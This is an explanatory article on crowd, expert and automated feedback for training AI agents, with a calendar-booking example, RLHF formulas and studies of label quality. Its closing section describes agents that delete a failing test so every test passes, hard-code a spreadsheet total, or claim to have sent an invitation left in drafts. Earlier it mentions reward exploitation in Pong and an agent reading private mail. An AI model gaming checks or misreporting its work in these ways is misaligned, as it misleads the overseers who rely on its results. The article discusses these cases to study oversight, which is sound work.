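# Expert, crowd and environment feedback for training AI agents

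## What feedback can an agent learn from, and what is it based on?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over many steps, usually to carry out a task that a person has set. The environment is whatever the agent observes and acts on, such as a simulator, a robot's surroundings, a web browser or a code repository. Developers train agents partly through feedback. They let the agent attempt tasks, get a judgement of how each attempt went, and adjust the agent to make better attempts more likely. The judgement may come from crowd workers (paid labellers with no special skill in the task), from experts who can do the task well themselves, or from a program that checks what the agent did to the environment. Experts cost more per hour than crowd workers, and a program costs little to run once written, so developers have good reason to ask what each can judge correctly.

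Much of the research on human feedback concerns chatbots, where a person reads two answers and picks the better one. Judging an agent's work is different, as an ordinary office task shows.

### An agent that books a meeting

Suppose a manager tells an agent to book half an hour with Dmitri at the first free time tomorrow. The environment is her calendar and the software around it. Researchers have built several practice environments like this. *WorkBench* (2024), a benchmark of workplace tasks, gives the agent 26 tools for reading and changing five databases. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026), an update of the benchmark, reports that the calendar holds 300 events and the inbox 500 emails.

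At each step the agent receives an observation and sends back an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets the problem up this way for simulated robots and video games. The same setup fits the calendar, where an action is a call to a tool, such as a search for events between two times, and the observation is the text that comes back. The state is the full contents of the databases, most of which the agent never sees. The event search in *WorkBench* returns at most five events, so an agent checking whether a busy morning has a gap may have to search several times over narrower windows.

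The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick its next action. In today's office agents, it is a large language model. The trajectory is the full record of the observations, actions and results of one attempt, in order. For the manager's request, the agent might first search tomorrow morning's calendar and get five events. It might then search again from 11:00, find nothing after 11:30, look up Dmitri's address, create an event for 11:30 and receive a confirmation.

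A reward is a number attached to a step. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that training tries to raise as

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

π is the policy, R is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the attempts that the policy produces. If γ is 0.9, a point earned at t = 5 adds 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, to the total. Yu and colleagues point out that the environment fixes the states, the actions and what follows from each, while the task designer has to supply R. The calendar software returns a confirmation when the agent adds an event, but it doesn't record whether this was the meeting the manager had in mind, so that information has to come from feedback.

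### Source, form and basis

Feedback varies in who or what gives it, what form it takes, and what information the judge had. People use the terms "human feedback" and "environment feedback" as if each were a single kind, but neither term separates these three properties.

Feedback can come from a crowd worker, an expert, the user or a program. An expert knows the particular task well; for the calendar, this might be an assistant who has kept the manager's diary for years and knows which meetings can move. Users have information that nobody else has. In *PEARL* (2026), for example, the agent faces a series of calendar clashes and must accept exactly one of several overlapping events each time, and the right choice depends on the user's preferences. The program can be a checker, which inspects the result of an attempt and returns pass, fail or a score, or a language model acting as judge. Researchers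 also often use scripted labels, computed from a known reward function instead of asking a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) object in *Uni-RLHF* that such experiments simulate a perfect expert with unlimited time, which real projects seldom have.

The forms are easiest to see side by side.

| Form | What the labeller does in the calendar task | What training gets |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Books the meeting while the software records each step | Behaviour to imitate |
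| Correction | Takes the agent's attempt and moves the event from 9:00 to 11:30 | A better version of a particular attempt |
| Comparison | Looks at two attempts and picks one, or calls a tie | An order, with no scores |
| Rating | Marks one attempt good, average or bad | A level for that attempt |
| Rubric | Goes through written criteria: right person, right length, earliest slot | Several marks, which the developer must combine |
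| Pass or fail | Decides whether the meeting is right | A single yes or no |

The types of feedback are less distinct than the table suggests. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change to an existing trajectory that makes it rank above the original, so every correction also provides a comparison. A demonstration doesn't start from an attempt by the agent. Some useful feedback, such as the standing rule "nothing before nine", fits none of the rows. It is a description under the scheme in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes describing something to an agent from evaluating or instructing it. The scheme also classifies feedback by how much behaviour it covers, from a single action to a segment to a whole episode.

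Feedback also differs in what the judge bases it on. The judge may have only a description, such as the agent's plan or its closing report that Dmitri is booked for 11:30. The judge may instead have a recording, either a video or a transcript, or may inspect the resulting state, in this case the calendar. Feedback is grounded when it depends on what the action caused and not only on how the action looked. Feedback on the closing report is therefore ungrounded, while feedback from inspecting the calendar is grounded. Feedback on a recording is grounded to the extent that the action's consequences appeared before the recording ended.

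Metz and colleagues sort human feedback along nine dimensions, but none quite captures whether a person judged the agent's actions or their results. The closest is whether the person observed the behaviour or only imagined it. Someone who watched the agent click "send" and someone who checked where the message went would both count as observers. Benchmark designers make the distinction more clearly. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) sorts tests by what they check at the end: an answer, an artifact such as a report, the state of the environment, or a workflow. It classes CRMArena as a test of answers, although its agents query a working customer database. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, grades the final state of the machine, not the commands that produced it.

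The source of feedback, its form and what it is based on vary more or less independently. Yu and colleagues list some methods where people supply demonstrations, goals or preferences, and others where AI models supply goals or preferences. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) likewise treats language models as a substitute source for much the same kinds of guidance that people give.

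In practice, the combination of the feedback's source and its basis matters more. Suppose the manager's assistant reads only the agent's closing report, which names the right person and day and a sensible hour, and approves it. If the agent invited a different Dmitri, she could not have caught the error from the report, despite her years of experience. A crowd worker looking at the finished calendar and the company directory could have caught it in a minute.

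Feedback from an automatic checker also depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the checker. *WorkBench* grades an attempt by comparing the final databases with the outcome in an answer key. One task was to push a meeting back by two hours, and the key had the meeting end at 6:30pm even though the instructions ruled out meetings that end after 6pm. Agents that rightly refused got no credit until Styles and Miller corrected the key. The program had compared the databases correctly, but the person who wrote the key had made a mistake. A checker can also be written by a language model, in which case it relies on that model's expertise. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to write the checker as a function that takes the database and returns true or false.

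### How comparisons become a reward

A comparison contains no number, and reinforcement learning needs one. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise preferences. Christiano and colleagues applied it to stretches of behaviour, in experiments that trained simulated robots and game players from people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. They assumed that each step has a hidden reward and that the labeller tends to prefer the clip with the larger sum:

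$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ². The reward model r̂ is trained on human judgements to score behaviour, and here it assigns a number to each pair of observation and action.

For example, an agent might make two attempts at the manager's booking. In the first, it searches the whole morning, picks the earliest free slot and invites the right Dmitri, and the reward model gives one point for each, a total of 3. The second attempt is the same except that the agent invites the wrong Dmitri, which earns nothing, so the total is 2. The model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first attempt with probability e³ / (e³ + e²), which is about 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%.

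The percentage depends only on the gap between the two totals. Totals of 103 and 102 also give 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal totals give 50%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one attempt is than another, but not how good either one is. A labeller who compares two botched bookings still picks a winner, and the label doesn't show that both were botched.

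Training uses the formula to infer the rewards from the labels. The reward model starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them until its predictions match the labellers' choices. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picks the first attempt. If the labeller picks the second, the penalty is 1.31, and the adjustment brings the two attempts' total rewards closer together. Training counts a tie as half a vote for each attempt and leaves out pairs that the labeller cannot compare. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This allowance lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%.

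The label applies to the totals, so when two attempts differ in more than one step, it does not show which step made the difference. Suppose the attempt with the wrong Dmitri had also left out the second search. A reward model that credited that search instead of the correct invitation could then fit the comparison equally well. Separating the effects of the two steps takes more comparisons in which they vary independently.

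### Two ways of training on feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on human judgements, usually through a reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard method. A pretrained policy produces candidate outputs, people compare them in pairs, a reward model learns to predict the comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the policy's score under that model. Christiano and colleagues ran these stages concurrently, so people kept judging the agent's current behaviour. Other methods do not use a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, covers one-stage approaches such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. With a chatbot, the two outputs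 are usually single answers to the same prompt, so the sum in the Bradley-Terry formula has only one term for each answer.

Training on checkable results replaces the reward model with a checker. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this. The rest of the RLHF objective stays, including a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but the reward is now a fixed amount for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The tasks there were mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a short program can test. For an agent, the checker has to look at the environment. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a task as an initial state, an instruction q and a set of J executable conditions v, and an attempt passes only if every condition holds:

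$$\text{Verify}(q, \tau, s_H) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \mathbb{I}\left[v_j(\tau, s_H) = 1\right]$$

The trajectory is τ, the final state is s_H, and the bracketed term is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it fails. For the manager's meeting, the conditions might be that exactly one new event exists, that it lasts thirty minutes, that it starts at 11:30, that it includes the right Dmitri, and that every other event is unchanged. Because the terms are multiplied, meeting only four of the five conditions gives 0. *Calendar Environment*, an open-source practice calendar, has slots for all the parts: a file that fills the starting database, the user's request, and database queries that verify the outcome. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also tests meeting booking with conditions on the end state.

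All-or-nothing rewards of this kind are sparse, as Yu and colleagues note of goals in general, so the agent learns nothing from a near miss. One remedy is to reward closeness to the goal, so that a meeting booked half an hour late scores higher than one booked on the wrong day, but somebody then has to decide what counts as close. Checking the final state is also not enough when the right outcome is no change. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a developer's report on a voice agent, treats "no change" as the expected result for questions and for requests that the agent should refuse. Because the final database alone cannot distinguish an agent that answered well from one that did nothing, the tasks in that report also include assertions about behaviour. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that checkers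 also reject right answers and accept wrong ones.

### Why actions are harder to label than answers

An agent's trajectory is longer than a chatbot's answer, which in easy cases contains everything the labeller needs. In *EnterpriseOps Gym*, a 2026 benchmark of simulated business software, calendar tasks take seven steps on average and up to 17. Across all its domains, the average is nine steps and the maximum is 34. The average context length, or amount of text the model has to take in, is 89,000, normally counted in word fragments. Even if much of that is tool documentation and database output, it is far more than a crowd worker reads for an ordinary comparison. Most of it hardly matters. Yuan and colleagues observe that long tasks often depend on a few decision points, and they let annotators mark those points directly, but someone still has to find them. In the calendar task, the important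 decision may be a single line in which the agent chose between two addresses.

A mistake's consequences can appear long after the step that caused them. If the first search missed a sixth event, nothing looks wrong at that step, so a labeller who rates the search when it happens will rate it well. The double booking appears several steps later, and the manager may notice it only the next morning. Serious mistakes have also become rarer, which makes them harder to find by reading samples. Styles and Miller report that unintended harmful actions, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for the best agent they tested in June 2026. At that rate, someone who reads fifty records should expect to find about one with such an action.

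The labeller also sees only part of what happened. In their 2026 runs, Styles and Miller still found agents that took the five events returned by a search for the full list. The transcript shows the same five events, so a labeller who relies on it will make the same mistake unless they know that the search limits its results. In another of their cases, the agent was to book a meeting only if Dmitri had overdue tasks. Two unfinished tasks were due that day, so strictly none was overdue, but the agent booked the meeting anyway. To mark that correctly, a labeller needs the task board, the date inside the sandbox and a strict reading of "overdue", none of which a recording of the booking provides. The finished calendar also doesn't show how the agent found Dmitri's address. An agent that read through the manager's private mail to find it leaves the same entry as one that used the company directory,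 and only the trajectory shows the difference.

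## Can crowd workers train an agent by comparing recordings of its behaviour?

Crowd workers have trained simulated robots to walk and run, and programs to drive and play video games, by watching pairs of short recordings and picking the better one in each pair. These tasks avoid most of the problems of judging an office agent, because a person can usually see within seconds whether the robot is upright or the car has crashed. The best-documented experiments date from 2017 to 2024 and use small networks, so they are better evidence about the method than about today's language-model agents.

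### The training loop

In Christiano and colleagues' method, the policy keeps training while people judge it. Software cuts pairs of clips from recordings of the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks one. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far, and the policy trains on its updated scores. The people comparing clips don't need to know how any of this works.

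The policy acts at random at first, so early clips of a robot show it flailing. A worker can still prefer the clip where it flails slightly more upright, and that choice gives the reward model initial data to learn from. Later clips show better behaviour, so the reward model learns finer distinctions from their labels. The software collects labels most often early in training, and the rate halves each time the total amount of training doubles.

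The policy produces far more behaviour than anyone could watch, and people in these experiments judged less than 1% of it. To choose which pairs of clips to show them, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent workers the ones on which the models' predictions differed most. If all three models predict the same choice, the worker's answer will probably change them little. The method is crude, though, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

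People have to keep providing labels while the policy trains. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy learned to get high scores from it while playing badly. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless, repetitive rallies. Training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that nobody has compared, where the score is a guess.

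The clips also have to be long enough to follow. The reward model learned much less from single frames than from clips. Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame watched, so the researchers settled on one or two seconds. Workers took three to five seconds to compare each pair, which is about 720 to 1,200 pairs an hour. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and many choices carry less because they are predictable or mistaken. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up, estimates that each person provides a few hundred bits an hour, and adds expert demonstrations to give the agent a better start.

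Even so, the labels were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

Workers can only judge what the clip shows. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), but viewers can't see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. A developer who cared about wear on a real robot's motors would have to measure it some other way.

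### How human labels compare with scripted ones

To find out how good the labels are, researchers use tasks with a known reward. They train one policy on that reward and hide it from two others, which learn from scripted labels and human labels respectively. They then score all three on the known reward.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents this way on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The labellers were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. With 700 comparisons for each robot task, the policies nearly matched those trained on the real reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as effective and just as effective as scripted labels based on the real reward. Each Atari game used 5,500 comparisons, and in many of the games human labels did about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels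 never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

These results are less certain than the learning curves make them look. Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, whereas the others average three or five. One of the researchers, not a contractor, labelled two of the eight robot tasks. The researchers also supplied the labels for the study's best-known result, in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. That result therefore isn't evidence about crowd workers, though it is good evidence that comparisons can teach a behaviour for which nobody has written a reward.

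In two of the tasks, human labels worked better than the alternatives because people favoured behaviour that helps an agent toward its goal, a pattern that recurs in later studies. Enduro is a racing game about passing other cars, and an agent that plays at random rarely passes any, so a script that adds up points would score most early clips the same. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the car was making progress toward passing, and the agent learned more from their preferences than from the game's own score. In a task with a four-legged robot, people were asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their labels also worked better than scripted ones.

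Yuan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison at a larger scale for *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 workers, aged 18 to 45, none of whom had experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. In the main experiments, workers compared clips from fixed collections of recordings rather than new clips from the policy as it trained. The reward model then scored every step in the collection, and the policy trained on the scored recordings. Algorithms for such training keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which limits the problem seen in Pong, but nobody sees or corrects the new policy's own mistakes.

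The driving results are the most favourable to crowd workers. The figures below are the shares of attempts that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Driving task | Hand-made reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Cutting in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The researchers carefully chose and balanced eight factors for the hand-made reward, so matching its performance using the judgements of untrained people is an achievement. However, the crowd labels did better on average only because of the left turn, and the hand-made reward did better in the other two tasks.

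Yuan and colleagues' claim that the scripted labels can count as expert labels is misleading. A script contains no knowledge of driving beyond what the designer wrote into the reward function. It also adds up only the rewards within the clip, so it may not penalise a car that is drifting toward a barrier when the clip ends, whereas a person can foresee the crash and mark the clip down. The crowd's lead over the script in two of the three tasks therefore doesn't show how crowd workers compare with experienced drivers.

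The study also claims that, after 2,000 comparisons per game, Atari agents trained on crowd labels matched agents trained on the game's own score. This roughly holds for Enduro, Pong and Q*bert. In Boxing, however, the crowd-trained agent scored 64.5 against 78.2 for the agent trained on the game's score, and in Breakout it scored 33.5 against 79.9. The Breakout runs varied a lot (the standard deviation for the agent trained on the game's score was 42), but it is hard to call the two agents equal when one averaged less than half the other's score. The agent trained on scripted labels did far worse in Breakout, at 3.0, possibly because the ball spends much of its time in flight, so a short clip often contains no points and a script can only call a tie.

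The reward model can also cause a bad result when the labels are good. Yuan and colleagues trained two types of reward model on the same crowd labels for one dataset of a hopping robot. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100, the agent scored 87 when trained with a simple network as the reward model and 23 with a transformer. It scored 97 with the hand-made reward.

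### Instructions, examples and filters

Before collecting their main data, Yuan and colleagues measured how much training the workers needed. The researchers, acting as the experts, labelled 300 clips from the left-turn task. Crowd workers then labelled clips under three conditions. Some had only the written description of the task. Others also saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. In the last condition, the researchers also mixed in some clips with known answers and discarded labels when accuracy on those clips fell below a threshold. Each addition raised agreement with the experts, which reached 98% when the description, examples and filter were used together.

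That figure covers only one task, the one where crowd labels later did best. Without similar figures for cruising and cutting in, we can't tell whether weaker labels explain the weaker results there. The figure also measures agreement with the people who wrote the instructions. Workers can evidently learn to apply the researchers' standard for a good left turn, but they would also have learned to apply a wrong one.

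### Why crowd labels fell behind late in training

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed comparison of crowd and scripted labels in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged every pair of clips, and the majority's choice became the label. In all, 2,033 paid participants from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of labels in the first 190,000.

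The scores below are shares of a reference return, the return achieved at the same point in training by a policy trained directly on the task's reward. The first-round figures come from a separate test in which the same clips received both kinds of label.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
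| Up to the last round | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The reference policy had hardly begun to train at that stage and was easy to match, so a score of 1.01 for running doesn't mean that the robot ran well.

Crowd labels did better in the first round even though they often differed from the scripted ones. The two matched on 71% of the pairs for standing, 75% for walking and only 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues think ties made the difference. Early on, both clips usually show aimless movement, and one will have earned slightly more reward by chance. The script always labelled that clip the winner, whereas people often called the clips equal. A tie trains the reward model to score two useless movements alike, while a forced choice would push it to find a difference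 that doesn't matter.

After the last round of labels, the order reversed. The crowd-trained policy hardly improved at standing, while the policy trained on scripted labels almost reached the reference. Metcalf and colleagues' explanation is that both clips in a pair now came close to the target, so people found them hard to tell apart.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why this would matter. In the calendar example, a gap of one point gave a 73% chance that the labeller would pick the better attempt. With a gap of a tenth of a point, the chance falls to 52.5%. Even if fifty people judged such a pair independently, their majority would be right only about 64% of the time. A script that adds up the reward gets the order right however small the gap. Small gaps matter most late in training, when the policy already stands and has to learn whether to straighten a little further.

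But Metcalf and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation poorly. If the pairs had become harder to compare, the workers should have disagreed more, but they disagreed less. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for complete agreement), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The researchers themselves suggest at one point that the comparisons were getting easier, because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. Standing had the largest shortfall, yet the workers came to agree on it more than on the other tasks.

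People may instead have agreed with one another on a standard that differed from the task's reward. As a group, they seem to have missed that the "walk" the robot learned from their labels was actually a run, with both feet off the ground at one moment. However, the labels for standing matched the scripted ones slightly more often in the later rounds, which counts against this explanation too. The shortfall is well supported, since each figure is based on ten runs, but its cause is unclear.

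After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues tested whether keeping only the pairs on which people agree would help with noisy labels. They trained the reward model on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs kept | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

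Random pairs worked better than high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the difference for running was within the normal variation between runs. High-agreement pairs are mostly easy ones, so keeping only those removes the ties and close calls, which probably help the reward model learn which differences are small. The filter in *Uni-RLHF* instead removed labels from people who failed questions with known answers, which left the hard pairs in.

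### Using comparisons only to guide exploration

In the standard loop, a labelling error becomes an error in the reward, which the policy then learns to exploit. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) avoids this by using the labels only to decide where the agent should explore.

One of their tasks is a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm has to open a sliding door, a microwave and a cabinet. A person sees pictures of two states that the robot has reached and clicks on the one closer to the finished task. From these clicks, a model learns to estimate the distance f from any state to the goal g. The robot then picks a state that it has visited before, returns to it, and tries random actions from there. Torne and colleagues call the chosen state a breadcrumb, and the chance of choosing a particular breadcrumb b is

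$$p(b \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\alpha f(b, g)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{-\alpha f(b', g)}}$$

The sum runs over all the states reached so far, and α sets how much to trust the estimated distances. Suppose α is 1 and the robot has reached three states, with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. It will explore from the nearest 67% of the time, from the middle one 24%, and from the farthest 9%. If the labels were so bad that they reversed the order, the robot would still explore from the best state 9% of the time, so it would keep making progress, but about seven times more slowly.

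The policy learns from the resulting recordings without using the labels. If the arm was heading for the microwave and ended up at the sliding door, the recording still shows a way to reach the sliding door. Training therefore treats whatever state the robot reached as if it had been the goal, and teaches the policy to imitate the actions that led there, a technique called hindsight relabelling. A wrong click can send the robot to a useless corner of the kitchen, but it can't teach the policy to go there when given a different goal.

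When Torne and colleagues added large amounts of noise to scripted labels in simulation, the robot took longer to learn but still found a solution. They also collected 2,678 labels for the kitchen task from 109 people in 13 countries, most of whom spent about two minutes on it. The robot learned better from these than from scripted labels based on a simple distance measure, probably because people noticed kinds of progress that the measure left out. Torne and colleagues call this crowdsourcing. The labellers had no special skill, but they were unpaid acquaintances of the research team and may have taken more care than paid strangers.

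The follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), used real crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In a simulated test, the researchers paid $0.50 for twelve questions, or about $15 an hour. Four of the twelve questions had known answers, and the researchers discarded the work of 12 of the 78 participants for not meeting their requirements.

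"Asynchronous" means that the robot keeps training whether or not anyone is labelling. In this system it also trains without anyone putting things back between attempts, so it may be unable to get from where it is now to a state close to the goal, which makes that state useless as an intermediate target. Balsells and colleagues therefore estimate from past recordings which states the robot can reach, and use the labels to choose only among those.

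The system was tested on two real robots, each of which started with about ten demonstrations. A wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room with 453 labels from 40 workers over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl across a table with 200 labels from 22 workers in an hour. These are small numbers of labels for real robots, though the demonstrations must be part of the reason so few were needed.

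Balsells and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between crowd workers and experts. In a simulated world of four connected rooms, they trained one agent on 445 labels from 66 crowd workers and another on 752 labels from 29 experts. The experts' labels gave no clear advantage. However, most of the experts specialised in computer science and robotics, and the task was to judge which of two positions on a map was closer to a goal. Anyone who can trace a path around a wall can do that, so the result gives no reason to expect crowd workers to match experts when the judgement takes skill.

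Using the labels only to guide exploration has drawbacks too. The assurance that bad labels won't mislead the policy applies only to the eventual result, and a real robot may not have time for the extra exploration they cause. The method also works only for tasks that amount to reaching a particular state. It can guide a robot towards opening a microwave, but it can't specify that the arm should move gently on the way.

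### Marking progress within a single recording

Clips are hard to compare when the attempts they show have little in common. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an agent in a simulated house. For five minutes, a person asks it questions or gives it instructions, such as to put a roll of tissue in the bathtub. Two episodes may involve different rooms, conversations and tasks, so asking which is better makes little sense. Starting both episodes from the same point wouldn't help much, because long interactions soon diverge.

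Abramson and colleagues instead asked people to watch one recording and click whenever the agent made visible progress or a visible mistake. For example, a rater would mark picking up the tissue roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as a mistake. The researchers collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes, or about 14 per episode. That is more than 900 times as many labels as Christiano and colleagues used for one Atari game, though their agent had only to play that game, while this one had to handle whatever a person might ask in the house.

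Each mark still works as a comparison. If a rater marks progress between the second minute and the third, the reward model should give the episode a higher value at the third minute than at the second. The reward for each step is the change in that value:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

U is the value that the reward model gives to everything the agent has seen and heard up to that point. If the value rises from 2.0 to 2.6 when the agent picks up the roll, the reward for that step is 0.6. If the agent then drops it and the value falls to 2.1, the reward is −0.5. Each label covers a much shorter stretch of behaviour than a judgement on the whole episode would, and the rater has already identified the step that mattered by choosing which moment to label.

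The agent first learned by imitating recordings of people. After training was complete, people gave it live instructions, and it succeeded 89% of the time. This was more often than an agent trained by imitation alone, and over 90% as often as a human in the same role. The researchers also trained agents on scripted rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming a colour. Those agents did well on the six tasks but poorly on scenarios taken from interactions with people, who phrased their requests in ways the scripts didn't cover.

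As in Pong, the reward model was reliable only for behaviour similar to what people had judged. In a separate test on building towers, the researchers collected 55,000 episodes, trained an agent, then collected another 66,000 with the new agent and trained again. The second agent was better on that task than both the first agent and human players.

Abramson and colleagues point out that these marks may make an agent short-sighted, because raters find it easiest to judge what has just happened and every mark counts equally in training. Suppose a person asks for the book at the bottom of a pile. The agent has to put the other books on the floor first, and raters who have learned to mark dropped objects as mistakes may mark each of those steps as a mistake too. An agent trained on enough of these marks might leave the pile alone and so never reach the book.

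## When can many unskilled labels replace a few skilled ones?

For the price of one expert's label, a developer can often buy several from crowd workers. The extra labels help when workers make mistakes independently, because the others outvote whoever is wrong, but not when an agent's attempt misleads most of them. A developer can't tell which is happening from average accuracy.

### A model of a fallible labeller

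The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for mistakes, since it gives the worse attempt some chance of winning. To let labellers differ in skill, researchers multiply the rewards by a reliability parameter β, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, do:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\beta r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\beta r(\sigma^2)}}$$

Here r is the total reward of an attempt. In the calendar example, the attempt that invites the right Dmitri scores one point higher. A labeller with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, as before. This rises to 88% with β = 2 and falls to 62% with β = 0.5 and 50% with β = 0.

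Low reliability alone does limited harm. Only the product of β and the reward gap affects a worker's choice, so if every worker has the same low β, the reward model learns rewards that are too close together but still in the right order. More labels then make up for the noise, but they can be expensive, since halving β roughly quadruples the number needed for close pairs. This assumes that β is above zero, so workers are right more often than wrong on every pair.

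### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

Suppose each worker is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of n workers is right, for odd n, is

$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five workers vote independently and each is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the majority is right 84% of the time. Nine workers raise this to 90%, and eleven to 92%. Nine of these workers can therefore replace an expert who is right 90% of the time, and it makes sense to use them if together they cost less. The number of workers needed rises quickly as their accuracy falls. If each is right 60% of the time, it takes about 40 to reach 90%.

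Now suppose workers are right 82.5% of the time on four fifths of the items but only 20% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70%.

| Votes per item | All items at 70% | Easy four fifths | Misleading fifth | Easy and misleading together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 82.5% | 20% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 96% | 6% | 78% |
| 11 | 92% | 99% | 1% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

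Adding votes never raises accuracy above 80%, and it makes the results worse on the misleading items. A single worker labels those correctly one time in five, while a vote of eleven workers almost never does. The level of agreement doesn't reveal these errors, because about 82.5% of workers agree on the right answer to an easy item and 80% agree on the wrong answer to a misleading one. A single expert who is right 85% of the time on both kinds of item would be more accurate than any crowd of this sort.

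Training can make this worse, because the policy learns to produce more of the misleading attempts, which may soon make up well over a fifth of what workers see.

### Which agent tasks mislead everyone

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways to combine labels, points out that majority voting implicitly assumes workers are equally reliable and statistically independent. Errors are plausibly independent when they come from misclicks or lapses of attention, but not when everyone looks at the same recording and it leaves out the relevant information.

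Office and coding agents produce many such recordings. An agent asked to total some expenses might type the sum into the spreadsheet as a plain number. The sheet looks finished, but the total will be wrong as soon as someone adds a row. An agent asked to repair a program might delete the failing test, so the screen shows every test passing. Another might report sending an invitation that is still in the drafts folder. If the first worker approves these attempts, the next ten probably will too.

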